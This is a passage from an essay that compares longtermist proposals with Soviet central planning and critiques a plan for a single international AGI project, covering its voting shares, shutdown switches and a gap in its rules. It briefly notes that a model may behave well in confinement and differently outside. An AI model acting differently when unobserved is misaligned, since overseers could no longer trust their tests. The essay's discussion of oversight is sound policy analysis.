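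Bostrom proposed this only for a world in which such inventions turn up. But he added that in some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention, and nobody could be sure in advance that it was coming. The condition therefore offers much less protection than it seems to, because a government that wanted the tags could always say that the invention was close.

Cremer and Kemp point out that Stalin used communism to justify a brutal dictatorship, though Marx never intended it to. They do not accuse longtermists of wanting a police state. In *The Hinge of History*, the philosopher Peter Singer makes the same comparison with communism, but says he doesn't think present longtermists would condone atrocities. Torres went further in the Current Affairs article *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), writing that Bostrom's philosophy contained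 everything needed for a genocidal catastrophe. In *Elites Against Extinction* (2021), the environmental scholar Tyler Harper calls this "rather hyperbolic", although he too thinks the field has neglected its ancestors' interest in eugenics.

Harper also reports that, not long after the bombing of Hiroshima, Julian Huxley told some 18,000 people at Madison Square Garden that a few hundred atomic bombs might usefully melt the polar ice and give the world a more pleasant climate. Huxley had campaigned against the Nazis and was speaking at a meeting about the dangers of nuclear weapons. His suggestion was as reckless as anything in the Soviet plans, but it did no harm because no government tried it.

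The comparison with Marx is a weak objection to longtermism, because rulers have misused nearly every popular idea, including Christianity and public health. Critics need to show that longtermism makes abuses more likely than they already are, given the other justifications governments have. The Patriot Act, for example, passed without any help from longtermism. Longtermists are also among the people who worry most about value lock-in, in which a regime like Stalin's might never end.

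Cremer and Kemp recommend that citizens' assemblies consider policies on extinction before governments adopt them. They argue that democracies avoid famines and are less likely to go to war, and that voters will not accept catastrophes that could kill them. Longtermists can reply that this protects only people who can vote. Most of the people extinction would affect are not yet born, and voters may neglect them much as Soviet planners neglected the towns around the Aral Sea. This is a good reason to speak up for future people in democratic debate, but not to bypass that debate, because the unborn cannot hold those who claim to represent them to account.

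### Whether longtermists have power or a blueprint

Longtermists do not command a state. Cremer and Kemp answer that longtermists are gaining influence, noting that a report by the UN Secretary-General has referred to existential risks and that Boris Johnson, as British prime minister, referred to Ord. This is the ordinary influence of successful academics, nothing like Gosplan's. A better answer for the critics is that the people who act on an idea are often not the people who thought of it.

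Longtermists can also say that preventing a catastrophe differs greatly from building a utopia. Popper would have agreed with part of this. He thought governments should reduce suffering rather than increase happiness, because people agree more readily about evils such as war and disease than about what would make everyone happy. He also argued that nobody can predict the course of history, since it depends on knowledge that people do not have yet, but he accepted long-range forecasts of isolated, repetitive systems such as the solar system. Searching for dangerous asteroids therefore passes his tests easily, while forecasting what AI will do to society in fifty years does not.

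Some longtermists aim to do more than prevent catastrophes. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026) argues that people today can also influence which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent. Trying to do that is much closer to remodelling a whole society than preventing catastrophes is.

In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organization where he works, MacAskill writes that utopianism "has a bad track record" and that any utopia people designed today would probably look abhorrent to their descendants. But he also thinks Popper's piecemeal method is not enough, because superintelligence would create many huge problems at once and people would need some way to decide which to deal with first. He compares viatopia to the high ground that lost travellers should head for.

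This is an improvement on the Soviet approach, because a government can look for high ground without claiming to know the destination. But MacAskill's provisional list of what viatopia needs includes structures stable enough that they "cannot be easily overturned". Popper valued democracy chiefly because it lets people get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. If the founders of a viatopia designed its structures badly, that stability would make the mistake hard to correct.

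### A single project to build AGI

One of the most centralized proposals in current macrostrategy is that governments should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a single project. Governments may do so without any encouragement from longtermists. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a 2024 report by a US congressional commission that called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first. MacAskill wants something safer. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organization that built the first global system of communications satellites. He describes the plan as unfinished and is sure that many of the details are wrong.

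The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need its approval to train any AI model with more than 10²⁷ operations. It would hire one or more companies to build AGI, pay for much larger training runs than would otherwise happen, and eventually build superintelligence. Other countries would receive a share of the profits if they agreed not to train such models themselves, and would lose all AI-related trade if they refused. With no rivals close behind, the project could stop for a few months at a dangerous moment.

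A monopoly also removes the rivals who might notice its mistakes. Lysenko's method lasted longer because every region used it, which left few fields for comparison. *Should there be just one western AGI project* points out that competing projects have a reason to scrutinize one another's systems, and that regulation could slow a race between them. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a narrower option, in which an international project would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that can do AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. More people outside the project would then understand the technology well enough to criticize it.

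MacAskill's plan gives some members the power to stop the project. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block one. Every founder's leader would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, half of which would be on American soil. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and six of them would have to agree to decrypt it.

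But the voting rules have a gap. The plan leaves 23 percent of the shares for later investors, and any that companies buy would carry no votes. If companies bought all of them and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 68 percent, a two-thirds majority by itself. Only the founders' separate veto could then check it, and the draft treaty at the end of the note omits that veto. The gap would be easy to close, but it shows how much depends on details that the stronger party would help to write.

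It is much less clear what anyone could undo. The treaty would be temporary, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The original Intelsat kept such a promise when a permanent agreement replaced the 1964 interim one in 1973. But communications satellites never gave the United States the power to ignore its partners. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, with its own automated army. Such a project could let the deadline pass without a permanent agreement.

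The plan repeats a Soviet habit in a smaller way by suggesting that governments could waive environmental restrictions to get enough power for the data centres. People living near the new power stations would then suffer harm that the project did not count.

Overall, the plan is clearly safer than a purely American project, the comparison MacAskill mainly has in mind. It gives members more power to stop the project than to reverse it.

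### Six checks

The Soviet cases suggest some checks that do not depend on anyone's motives:

| Check | Soviet case | For an AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before scale | Lysenko's planting method became the rule while its first oaks were a few months old. | Test models in confinement, and decide beforehand which results would stop the work. |
| Protected critics | The police shot Palchinsky, and water engineers kept quiet about the Aral Sea. | Let staff report dangers to outsiders without losing their jobs. |
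| Independent measurement | Managers hid capacity from the planners who set their targets, and OGAS would have relied on the same managers. | Use evaluators whom the project neither chooses nor pays. |
| Reversibility | A dam restored the northern Aral Sea, but millions now depend on the water that the southern part needs. | Delay steps that nobody can take back, such as publishing a model or giving AI control of weapons. |
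| A right to refuse | Bogdanov's blood exchanges used volunteers, and he was the one they killed. Farms had no choice about planting trees. | Let members leave, and let non-members stay out without fear of attack. |
| An end point for emergency powers | The tree-planting plan ended only after Stalin died. | Make special powers lapse on a fixed date unless members vote to renew them. |

These checks have drawbacks. Letting many outsiders inspect a project's models makes the models easier for spies to steal. Trials take time, and they cannot cover every danger. Human extinction cannot be tested on a small scale, and a model that behaves well in confinement may behave differently outside. Renewal votes will not help if members renew everything out of habit. The case for the checks is strongest where a mistake would be hard to correct, so a government trying a new pandemic alarm in one city needs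 few of them.

Critics in free countries also need more protection than people may assume. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over their paper, partly because people disagreed about whether it would cost them and their institutions funding. Soviet biologists suffered far worse, and Cremer and Kemp did publish. But a field with only a few large funders can discourage criticism without anyone ordering it to. Evaluators and critics of an AGI project would need several independent sources of funding.

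The right to refuse is the hardest check to apply. Someone who declined to join Fedorov's common task would have endangered no living person, but a country that insisted on building an unsafe superintelligence could endanger everyone. A reasonable rule might let countries refuse to join a project but still require them to follow basic safety limits. The 1987 ozone treaty worked somewhat like this. Its members restricted trade in the banned gases with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined without anyone having to use force. Governments would find it much harder to accept such limits on AGI, because a country that gave up building it would have to trust the countries that kept building it.
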